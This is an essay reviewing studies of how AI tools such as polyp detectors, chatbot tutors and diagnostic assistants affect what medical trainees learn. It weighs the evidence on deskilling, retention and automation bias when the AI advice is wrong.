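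Patients should also be assigned to trainees at random where possible, so that neither group gets more patients likely to have adenomas. For some patients, an expert could repeat the examination straight away and count what the trainee missed. This can reveal differences that don't show up in ADR. In a Japanese trial that Altal and colleagues include, trainees' ADR was no higher with CADe, but they missed 25.6% of adenomas with it and 38.6% without. The main trial would need to make this comparison with the software off for both groups. It should also count advanced adenomas and serrated lesions separately, and record withdrawal times.

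The number of trainees matters more than the number of patients. A trial would need about 1,400 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ADRs of 30% and 35%, if all trainees were equally skilled. If their true ADRs instead had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and each trainee did 100 unaided colonoscopies, the trial would need nearly 40 trainees in each group. Adjusting for each trainee's starting ADR could reduce that number, but the trial would probably still need many hospitals.

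Such a trial would have to withhold CADe from some patients. This may be justifiable because, although CADe raises ADR, nobody has yet shown that it prevents cancers or deaths. The American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline made no recommendation for or against CADe for that reason, and Zhou's unit at Stanford stopped using it after a three-month trial found no benefit.

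## What students retain from language-model assistants

Polyp-detection software marks a spot and leaves the endoscopist to decide what it is, whereas a language-model assistant can make that decision and give reasons for it. Teachers can also instruct the assistant to withhold its answer and question the student instead. Readers can therefore infer little about what students practised from the fact that they "used ChatGPT".

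### One swollen knee, two kinds of help

In an invented case, a 68-year-old man comes to hospital with a knee that has been red, hot and very painful for two days. He has had gout before, and his temperature is 38.2 °C. The main worry is a bacterial infection of the joint, which can look just like gout and destroy cartilage within days.

A student who relies on the assistant for the diagnosis types in the patient's details and asks what is wrong. The assistant lists infection and gout as the most likely causes, explains that neither the fever nor the history is enough to tell which it is, and recommends drawing fluid from the joint before starting antibiotics. The student agrees and writes this in the notes. The advice is good and the patient benefits, but the student did not have to think of infection, doubt the obvious explanation or choose the test.

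A question-asking assistant starts by asking for the student's own diagnosis. The student says gout, because the man has had it before. The assistant asks what else makes a single joint hot, and which cause would do the most harm if missed. The student thinks of infection, but suggests measuring uric acid in the blood to tell the two apart. As a hint, the assistant says that uric acid can be normal during an attack of gout and high in people who have never had one. The student then suggests testing fluid from the knee. The assistant agrees and adds that finding gout crystals would not rule out infection, because a joint can have both.

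The second conversation takes much longer, but the student makes every decision, including two poor ones. Chen, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education*, call the assistant's role here the "Socratic tutor". *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* points out that general chatbots often give direct answers, so students probably won't get this kind of tutoring by default.

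The second student would probably do better with the next hot joint when working alone. But none of the health education trials described below directly compares the two kinds of assistant, and the best tests come from school mathematics and online experiments.

### Mathematics practice with a plain or a guarded chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran at a school in Turkey over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another used GPT Base, which was GPT-4 with an ordinary chat interface. The third used GPT Tutor, a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints and not the answer.

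Students' practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that its users did no better on the test than students who had practised alone.

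Hints alone may not be enough if students can choose when to ask for them. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes a two-year trial of Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot, in 18 middle schools. Students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and the gains in test scores were about the same as those from practising on Khan Academy without generative AI.

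In their own experiment, Asher and colleagues built a tutor that stepped in after every attempt. They taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems, such as a yard with a gate in one side. After each attempt, participants got one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct answer alone
- the answer with a standard explanation
- the same, plus an account of their own mistake written by Gemini 3.5 Flash
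- a conversation in which Gemini withheld the answer and asked questions that led towards it

On a test at the end of the session, the group that had answered Gemini's questions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups on problems like those they had practised. Explaining each person's own mistake gave no detectable benefit over the standard explanation. The conversations nearly doubled the length of the session, so some of the gain may come from extra time on the problems. A teacher with a fixed hour might get as much from setting more problems.

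### Giving up sooner

A student who loses access to AI may do worse because they know less or because they try less hard. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure effort as well as accuracy. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments. In the first, participants were given 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". It then disappeared without warning. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so skipping mostly meant not trying.

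Participants who had lost access to the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% solved and 11% skipped among those who had never had it. Part of this gap is an artefact of how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying from GPT-5. As a result, the comparison group lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of 191.

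The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems beforehand. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the AI got 76% of the final questions right, against 89% for the others, and skipped more of them (8% against 1%).

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how they had used it:

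| Main use of GPT-5 | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it (comparison group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so these results do not establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. In the table, people who ignored GPT-5 did much better than the comparison group, although neither group had its help. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more determined to begin with, in ways that three easy problems could not reveal. People who asked for hints may have differed from those who asked for answers in the same way.

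### How far this carries over to clinical trainees

The school experiment is the closer match to medical teaching because the students were learning part of their normal curriculum over several sessions. Medical students are older, have chosen their subject and must pass exams without a chatbot, which should make them less inclined to copy. But a resident with ten patients waiting has a stronger reason to take the answer than a teenager does. The experiment is good evidence that an answer-giving chatbot can leave learners worse off than ordinary practice, but the 17% is not an estimate of the effect on a hospital ward.

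Fractions are further from clinical work. Liu and colleagues were mostly testing a skill that adults had learned years before, so the fall in performance probably came more from lost effort or momentum than from a failure to acquire the skill. They tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours, and they paid participants the same however well they did. Doctors can't skip a patient, so the nearest equivalent to skipping a problem might be ordering a scan or calling a specialist before thinking the case through. It would be worth testing whether residents do this sooner after using a chatbot.

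### Remembering facts

Studies in health education have mostly tested facts, and the results look better for AI than those from the school.

Kalam, Masoud and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*, randomly assigned 33 first-year students at Georgetown University to answer ten multiple-choice questions with help. Ten students used GPT-4, 12 searched the internet without AI, and 11 used lecture slides and electronic textbooks. The groups' average scores were 9.6, 9.1 and 6.6, respectively. A week later, they answered the same questions without help and averaged 6.2, 5.6 and 4.4.

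The first scores reflect the assistance students had, while the second could reflect learning. The ChatGPT group scored highest on the second quiz, but with so few students the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.118). Kalam and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 72 students. Memory could also explain the order of the groups. Each group's average fell by between 34% and 39%, so students may have remembered a similar share of the answers they had found the first time. They finished the second quiz in a little over two minutes, which suggests that they recognized the questions more than they worked out the answers. Because the second quiz repeated the questions, it could not test whether students would apply the same knowledge to a new one.

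A study from Tamil Nadu followed students for longer and reported a much bigger difference. Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, had 149 second-year medical students each study one family of antibiotics from textbooks and another with AI. Students studied each family for an hour after a short lecture, then answered 15 short questions, marked out of 30, on topics such as how the drugs work and what harm they can do.

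| Test | After textbooks (aminoglycosides) | After AI (quinolones) |
|---|---|---|
| Before studying | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Immediately after | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| One week later | 12.5 | 19.2 |
| One month later | 7.8 | 15.5 |

After a month, students had forgotten nearly everything they had gained from the textbooks but remembered about half of the material on quinolones, which they had studied with AI. AI may have caused the difference, but there are other possible explanations. Everyone studied with textbooks first and with AI at least a month later, when they knew to expect tests after a week and a month. Quinolones may be easier to remember. Nobody recorded what students did between tests, so some may have gone back to the chatbot to revise. The one-month comparison also left out about a third of those enrolled.

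Students chose between ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, and the researchers did not record the versions. The study can't establish which assistant helped, if any did.

In group discussions, some students admitted that they had only read or copied the AI's answers, while those who remembered more described asking it one question after another. This fits the pattern in the fractions experiment and has the same weakness, because keen students probably ask more questions and remember more anyway. These differences in how students used the AI might help explain why one-month scores varied about twice as much after AI as after textbooks, but so might private revision by some students.

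### ChatGPT with a teacher in the room

In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, Hong, Huang and Gao (2026) randomly assigned 45 first-year residents in Fujian, China, to study in one of three ways for an hour a day over three weeks. One group used textbooks, guidelines and search engines, and another used only GPT-4o. The third also used GPT-4o, but replaced one hour a week with a tutorial in which a senior doctor helped them check and correct the model's answers.

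After the three weeks, the groups took a 150-question exam, apparently without AI. The tutorial group averaged 128.4, the group with GPT-4o alone 119.9 and the textbook group 110.6. There was no later test. All the questions were multiple choice and 120 had no image, so the exam measured knowledge about ultrasound much more than skill in using it.

The ranking is less certain than the title suggests. The paper gives two different p-values for the overall comparison, 0.02 and 0.0002, and neither matches the published averages and standard deviations, which imply a value of about 0.05. On those figures, the tutorial group probably did better than the textbook group, but the differences between each of these groups and the group with GPT-4o alone could easily be due to chance. The trial also had no group that received the tutorials without ChatGPT, so it can't rule out that three hours with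 a senior doctor would have helped just as much after reading a textbook.

Still, residents had good reason to want a teacher. When Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 150 questions, it got 85% of the text questions right but only 14 of the 30 with images, so a resident who used it to interpret scans would often have read a fluent explanation of the wrong answer. Even so, residents who studied with GPT-4o alone averaged 21.4 out of 30 on the image questions, about the same as the textbook group's 20.3, so these scores show no sign of mis-skilling.

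### Reasoning about patients

A student may remember that joint infection causes fever and still not think of it when a patient with a swollen knee has a history of gout. A trial in orthodontics came closer to testing whether trainees can use what they remember. In *Application of an AI-enhanced interactive virtual clinical reasoning training system*, Niu, Wen and colleagues (2026) divided 74 Chinese residents into two groups of 37. Both groups had the same lectures and four hours of case discussion with the same instructors.

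In one group, each resident first worked through the cases alone on a system built on DeepSeek-V4. The resident interviewed a simulated patient, examined the mouth, made a diagnosis and planned treatment. The system commented on the resident's reasoning, following rules that senior teachers had written based on mistakes residents made in a pilot test. The other group discussed the cases together without the system. Both groups had received case summaries beforehand.

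A week later, everyone took the same exam. On three written cases, residents who had used the system scored 25.2 out of 30 and the others scored 22.8. On theory, the scores were 64.7 and 64.3 out of 70, respectively. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the system improves reasoning more than memory. That may be true, but both groups got about 92% of the theory marks, which left little room for a difference.

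The gain on the written cases is probably the best evidence in this group of studies that practice with a language model can improve later reasoning, but it is less clear that the language model caused the gain. Residents using the system had to question the patient and commit to a diagnosis alone, as students did with Iliad in 1990, while the others worked in groups and could leave the talking to colleagues. Residents using the system also had it for a week before class, and nobody recorded how long either group prepared. It is also doubtful that the allocation was random, because residents numbered 1 to 37 went into one group and 38 to 74 into the other, and the paper does not explain how they got their numbers.

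Two smaller pieces of evidence also favour comments on students' own attempts. In *Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students*, students interviewed four simulated patients, and some received feedback from ChatGPT after each interview. By the end, those who received feedback scored 3.60 for clinical decision-making, against 3.02 for those who did not. Chen and colleagues list this trial as having 21 participants and using ChatGPT 3.5. The difference was only just statistically significant, and students did not get significantly better at focusing their questions.

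The other is a Turkish trial described in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence–Driven Chatbots in University Level Dental Education*. Whenever one of the 55 fifth-year dental students in one group misdiagnosed an X-ray, GPT-4o wrote a study guide on the mistake. This group improved by 3.6 points on a 15-question test, compared with 1.3 points for 55 students who were told only whether each answer was right. The result shows that an explanation helps. It would be interesting to know whether a textbook page would have worked as well, since a standard explanation worked as well as a personal one in the fencing experiment.

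*AI Use for Medical Students*, by Turney, Young and colleagues, reviews a randomised trial by Çiçek and colleagues in which 129 first-year students in Turkey received feedback on written cases from either ChatGPT or experts. The two groups' overall scores did not differ, either immediately or ten days later, but students who received expert feedback did better on complicated urinary infections.

Turney and colleagues see some evidence of deskilling in that last result. But first-year students had very little clinical skill to lose, and the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's comments on difficult cases were worse. The comments had also gone through an extra step of translation from English into Turkish. Every student received some kind of feedback, so the trial cannot show how much either kind taught them.

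### How little of the research tests this

That trial is one of only four studies that Turney and colleagues identified from 420 records when they searched three databases in October 2025 for research on how AI affects medical students' clinical skills. The four studies included 408 students, but 184 of these only answered a survey about their opinions. Another 16 solved cases with ChatGPT, guidelines or online references in front of them, so their results measure aided performance. A further 79 took a biochemistry course, where those taught with the chatbot Kimi scored 77.3 in the exam and the others scored 66.5. Only the 129 students in Çiçek's trial took a delayed test of reasoning about patients.

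The review left out residents and searched only for papers that dealt directly with lost or stunted skills, so there is more than one relevant trial. A broader search leads to much the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues found 28 studies of generative AI in teaching clinical reasoning, published up to April 2026, and 24 reported an improvement on at least one measure of performance. Most were small and tested people immediately, and some of the largest gains came from having the model's help during the test. In one such study, people were right 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without it.

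The longest follow-up is in *Integrating ChatGPT into knowledge-retrieval tutorials in undergraduate medical education*, where teachers supervised students as they used ChatGPT to practise recalling what they knew. The students' scores on harder multiple-choice questions rose and were still higher three months later, though the extra three months of medical school may have contributed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 310 papers about AI in medical schools, none of which had assessed how AI affects students' clinical reasoning or critical thinking.

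## How trainees respond when the advice is wrong

Few studies of learning closely examine how trainees respond when the tool is wrong. Other experiments do, usually by mixing incorrect advice with correct advice. Their results are easy to misread because following a tool can be a sensible policy even though it guarantees some errors.

### When following the advice is reasonable

In a hypothetical example, a detector classifies 90% of chest scans correctly and a first-year resident working alone classifies 60% correctly. If the resident always follows the detector, they will be right 90% of the time, which is better for patients than the resident working alone. To exceed 90%, the resident would need the ability, which they now lack, to tell good advice from bad.

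Residents have to be surprisingly good at telling when the detector is wrong before overruling it improves their results. Suppose the detector's errors are unrelated to the resident's. In 100 scans, there will be about 6 in which the detector is wrong and the resident's own answer is right, and 36 in which the detector is right and the resident is wrong. Even a resident who overrules the detector in half of the 6 and only a tenth of the 36 gains 3 correct answers and loses 3.6, and so does slightly worse than one who always follows the detector.

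To come out ahead, the resident must be more than six times as likely to overrule wrong advice as right advice. The general rule is:

*Break-even ratio* = the tool's odds of being right ÷ the trainee's odds of being right

Suppose a detector reads 90% of scans correctly and a resident working alone reads 60% correctly. Their odds of being correct are 9 and 1.5, so if their errors are independent, the detector is right 6 times as often as the resident when they disagree. Once the resident can read 80% of scans correctly alone, the ratio falls to 2.25. If the resident then overruled half the wrong advice and a tenth of the right advice in these disagreements, they would read about 92% of scans correctly.

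Trainees learn to improve on the tool's advice mainly by getting better at the task itself. The most direct way to notice that a box wrongly marks a blood vessel is to look at the spot and recognise the vessel, which is the skill the resident came to learn. Some clues need less skill. For example, a resident could learn early on that a detector does badly on children's scans, or that it is often wrong when it gives a probability near 50%.

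The simple sum also treats every error as equally harmful and doesn't account for differences between patients. A tool that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse with some of them. A resident who always agrees with the software provides no second check on it, even if the hospital counts the resident's reading as one.

### Wrong labels on mammograms and eardrums

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

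When the AI's suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced group graded 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced group 24.8% and the very experienced group 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in practice could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

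The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so these figures don't show how much wrong advice lowered their accuracy. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged this. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Over all 40 mammograms, the less experienced readers' results work out at roughly 62%, below the 70% they would have got by copying every suggestion. The very experienced group reached about 71%.

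Part of the problem may arise before readers evaluate anything. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Telling readers to think harder about the advice would not help much if they had barely looked at the cancer.

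In a Swedish experiment reported in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 medical students and primary care doctors 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. Participants first answered unaided, choosing between a normal ear, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that seemed to come from an AI system. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities so that they favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for 3.

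| Clinical experience | People | Accuracy where advice was right, before and after seeing it | Accuracy where advice was wrong, before and after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

In Hedman and colleagues' figures, the most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 points, more than any other group's. This contradicts the paper's statement that these doctors "were not misled" by the wrong suggestions. But they had more right answers to lose, and they lost a bit over a third of them, while the students lost about half of theirs.

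The difference between the groups is clearer in how they changed their minds. Based on percentages calculated from Hedman and colleagues' ratios, students who were right at first and then saw wrong advice ended up wrong about 58% of the time, while students who were wrong at first and then saw right advice corrected themselves only about 48% of the time. For the most experienced doctors, the figures were about 47% and 60%. Students were the group most prone to both automation bias (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (not following right advice), and they changed their answers slightly more often when they should have kept them.

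So these students did not simply trust the software too much. They seem to have had trouble knowing when to trust it.

The result needs some caution because it rests on only three photographs, which were harder than the others even before anyone saw the advice. People also changed right answers to wrong ones without being misled, in about 9% of cases where their first answer and the advice were both right. The percentages for changed answers are approximate, because the published counts of individual decisions give a final accuracy of 70%, whereas the paper reports 75%.

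*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a similar weakness in radiography students. After seeing a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no decision, the students gained 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right, close to the 13.4 points for all participants. When the AI was wrong, the students lost 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 for all participants.

Trainees can also gain the most from good advice, as Schramm and colleagues (2026) found with brain MRI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than both students without one and the model alone. They could not have outperformed the model just by copying it, so they must have rejected at least some of its mistakes or got more out of it than it produced alone. This is an assistance effect, but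 it is a good counterexample to the idea that novices can only defer.

### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

Hospitals and medical schools often propose AI training as the remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

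The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual reference works. The researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

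The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% and the group given recommendations with errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The course evidently did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all the doctors in it were trained. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. The group with errors received bad advice in place of good advice in three cases, and some of the gap between the groups may reflect the lost help.

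The doctors also did far better than they would have by copying the AI, which was wrong on every altered case. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group must have got about 62% of the altered ones right. Some may have spotted the errors, and others may never have looked at the recommendation. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt meant to make AI-trained doctors more careful.

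A simpler measure is the warning under many chatbots that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on medical students in a randomised trial and found that it didn't work. This is not very surprising, because the warning is the same on every answer. It can lower a student's trust in all of them but doesn't show which one is wrong.

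### Reasons for right and wrong answers

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any diagnosis, including an incorrect one. This can make it hard for trainees to use a tool's explanation to spot wrong advice, even though seeing the reasons should let them accept the sound ones and reject the rest.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how trainees respond to wrong advice, using 257 clinical-year medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 multiple-choice cases with five options and divided 100% between the options according to how likely each seemed. They did this once alone and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came with an explanation, and whether it named one answer or gave probabilities for several. Students earned more when they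 put more probability on the right answers.

The errors in this experiment were GPT-4o's own. The researchers ran the model on all 817 exam cases in the bank, where it got 73.4% right, and drew the 15 cases at random. Students' accuracy is the average probability they gave to the right answer after seeing the advice.

| GPT-4o's answer | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
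| Right (73% of decisions) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong (27% of decisions) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Explanations helped overall, by about 3.3 points, because GPT-4o was right much more often than wrong. If the benefit when a model is right and the harm when it is wrong did not change, explanations would do more good than harm with any model that was right more than about 44% of the time.

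Explanations raised students' scores by moving them closer to simply deferring to GPT-4o, but did not make them better judges of its advice. Students averaged 68% without explanations and 70% to 72% with them. Putting 100% on GPT-4o's answer every time would have scored about 73%.

Wrong advice did the most harm to students who had initially considered the correct diagnosis the most likely. After wrong advice without an explanation, they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 35.7%, and with an explanation, 21.3%. Even without an explanation, wrong advice had evidently led many of them to abandon a correct diagnosis. For students who had been wrong at first and then saw correct advice, an explanation raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. The same explanations would therefore have quite different effects in a strong class and a weak one.

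Khanna and colleagues argue that people can't tell good explanations from misleading ones, because the model writes both equally well, but the evidence for this is mixed. The researchers used how far each student's probabilities moved to calculate how accurate the student seemed to think the advice was. With explanations, students treated right advice as if its source were 88% accurate and wrong advice as if its source were 79% accurate. Without explanations, the figures were 84% and 76%. By this measure, students had some sense of which advice was worse, and explanations raised their trust in both kinds without changing the gap much. The researchers conclude that explanations made students less discerning, but they base this on a different measure, the total change in a student's probabilities.

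Without an explanation, students were somewhat more cautious when the advice gave probabilities for several diagnoses instead of one firm answer. After wrong advice, students who saw probabilities kept 18.2% on the right answer, against 10.4% for those who saw a single recommendation. With an explanation added, the figures fell to 11.6% and 7.3%. Because the fall was larger for students who saw probabilities, the researchers describe probabilities as making the harm from explanations worse. Those students still did slightly better on these cases than students who saw one answer.

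Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that better rationales made people more willing to accept suggestions, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

### Why a doctor may resist the same explanation

Experience seems to change how people use an AI's explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of skin conditions to 623 members of the public, 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students. Participants saw an image model's diagnosis and confidence level, either alone or with a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early language model that could analyse pictures.

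Members of the public only had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. When the model was right, the written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the answer alone. When it was wrong, the explanations lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the answer alone. GPT-4V overstated vague features, such as a slight unevenness in a mole's shape, more often than it invented features, which it rarely did.

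The doctors had a harder task, naming the disease from many possibilities. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice did not reduce their accuracy, and that they did best when the AI gave its answer without an explanation. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, says this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

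That is plausible, but the doctors' steady accuracy is weak evidence for it. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice had little room to lower their accuracy.

The comparison with students is more useful here because they did the same task as the doctors. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the students were noticeably more likely than experienced doctors to defer to wrong advice. Zewe adds that the participants who deferred most were those who did worst without AI. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the weakest readers have the most to gain from following the advice. It also means the people who most need to learn the task are the least likely to notice when they are learning something false from the tool.

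*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study of 16 working kidney specialists and obstetricians using AICare, a system that predicts a patient's risk, shows which test results influenced the prediction and adds a written recommendation. Senior clinicians opened more of the underlying data and looked for reasons to doubt the prediction, which took them slightly longer. Junior clinicians explored less and used the display mainly to organise their own analysis. Overall, clinicians were more confident with AICare but about as accurate as without it.

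With a rare blood disease, a doctor may also sense that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors tended to give a model's biased answers poor or neutral ratings, yet their own diagnoses often failed to improve after they saw these answers, and sometimes got worse. Showing them the model's full reasoning did not help.

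### A trial in which students were guessing

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had not yet started their main hospital placements, to three groups of 37. All the students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no explanations, one had correct AI-generated explanations, and one had misleading explanations written to sound plausible.

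Solan (2026) reports in *Study* that students got 21% right without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. The researchers concluded that false AI guidance harms beginners more than correct guidance helps them.

The students without explanations were almost certainly guessing. The 21% is close to the score expected from picking at random, which is about 20% because licensing exam questions usually have five options. Of these students' wrong answers, 25% were the particular option that the misleading explanations promoted, which is the share expected from choosing at random among four wrong options.

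The trial therefore shows that people who have no idea of the answer will follow a confident explanation. It can't show that misleading explanations damaged the students' diagnostic ability, because they had no ability to answer these questions in the first place. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted, which means that students chose it for about 64% of all questions. On the most persuasive questions, 82% of students chose it. Their deference wasn't unreasonable, since they had nothing better to go on.

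It is harder to explain why the correct explanations had almost no effect on students' choices. If misleading explanations steered students to an option 64% of the time, correct ones should have steered many of them to the right answer and raised scores far above 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option, or the right answers seemed less believable. Whatever the reason, the two kinds of explanation were not equally persuasive, so the trial is poor evidence that learners are generally more open to false explanations than to true ones. In the Wuhan experiment, where students knew enough to form their own opinions, explanations had effects of similar size in both directions.

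The results on confidence are more reliable. On a three-point scale, students' average confidence was 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct explanations and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students in the misleading group were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A student who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to look it up, which is one way deference could lead to mis-skilling.

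### Reasons without a recommendation

All of these explanations came with an answer, which a student can take without using the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tried leaving the answer out. In three experiments, people made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI, and the researchers checked whether they learned anything.

In the first experiment, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing. They made better decisions than people without help, but did not learn. In the second, people chose first and then saw both, with the same result. In the third, people saw only the explanation and had to work out the decision themselves. They made better decisions and learned.

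Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people learned because they had to think about the explanation to use it. The hint about uric acid in the swollen knee example also makes the student think, because it leaves the conclusion to them.

The participants were not clinical trainees, and their decisions were much simpler than a diagnosis. It is also unknown how well the approach works when the explanation is wrong. Students might catch a false fact more easily when no conclusion is attached, because they have to reason with it, or they might remember it longer for the same reason. But the third experiment is a rare case in which people made better decisions with help and also learned from it. It also suggests that learners and experts may need opposite designs, since the dermatology doctors did best with an answer and no explanation.

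### Planted errors and rare ones

Much of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers made up the AI advice (Dratsch and colleagues; Hedman and colleagues) or altered it (Qazi and colleagues). This let them choose where the errors fell and give everyone the same ones, but invented errors may be cruder or subtler than real ones. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments as a "signal", a result that raises a hypothesis without establishing it.

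The errors were also frequent. Advice was wrong for 3 in 10 of the main set of mammograms, 1 in 7 eardrums and half of the cases given to one group of Pakistani doctors. Researchers need many errors to measure their effect in an hour, but no hospital would knowingly buy a detector that misgraded 30% of mammograms. The total harm in these experiments is therefore much greater than a good tool would cause.

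Trainees could follow a larger or smaller share of wrong advice in practice than in experiments. A participant who catches the software in three mistakes within half an hour may start checking everything, while a resident who has seen it be right for weeks has little reason to. If so, the experiments overstate how often trainees will meet bad advice but understate how readily they will accept it.

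The language models in these studies are also old. GPT-4V and GPT-4o are far behind the models of late 2026, which would probably have an error rate below GPT-4o's 27% on the Wuhan exam cases. Following a better model's advice should be safer on average, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot and better argued.

If a detector is right 99% of the time, a resident who is right 60% of the time alone would need to be 66 times as likely to overrule wrong advice as right advice to do as well as by always accepting it. The ratio would be about 25 for a resident who is right 80% of the time, and about 5 even for a specialist who is right 95% of the time. For a trainee, overruling such a tool would nearly always be a mistake. A resident reading 2,000 scans a year would see only about 20 wrong results, and would learn from them only if somebody pointed them out.

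With software this reliable, it might matter little to patients if trainees lose their independent judgement, but only if errors stay rare and evenly spread. A detector that is 99% accurate in the hospital that tested it can be much less accurate after a change of scanner or in a clinic with different patients.

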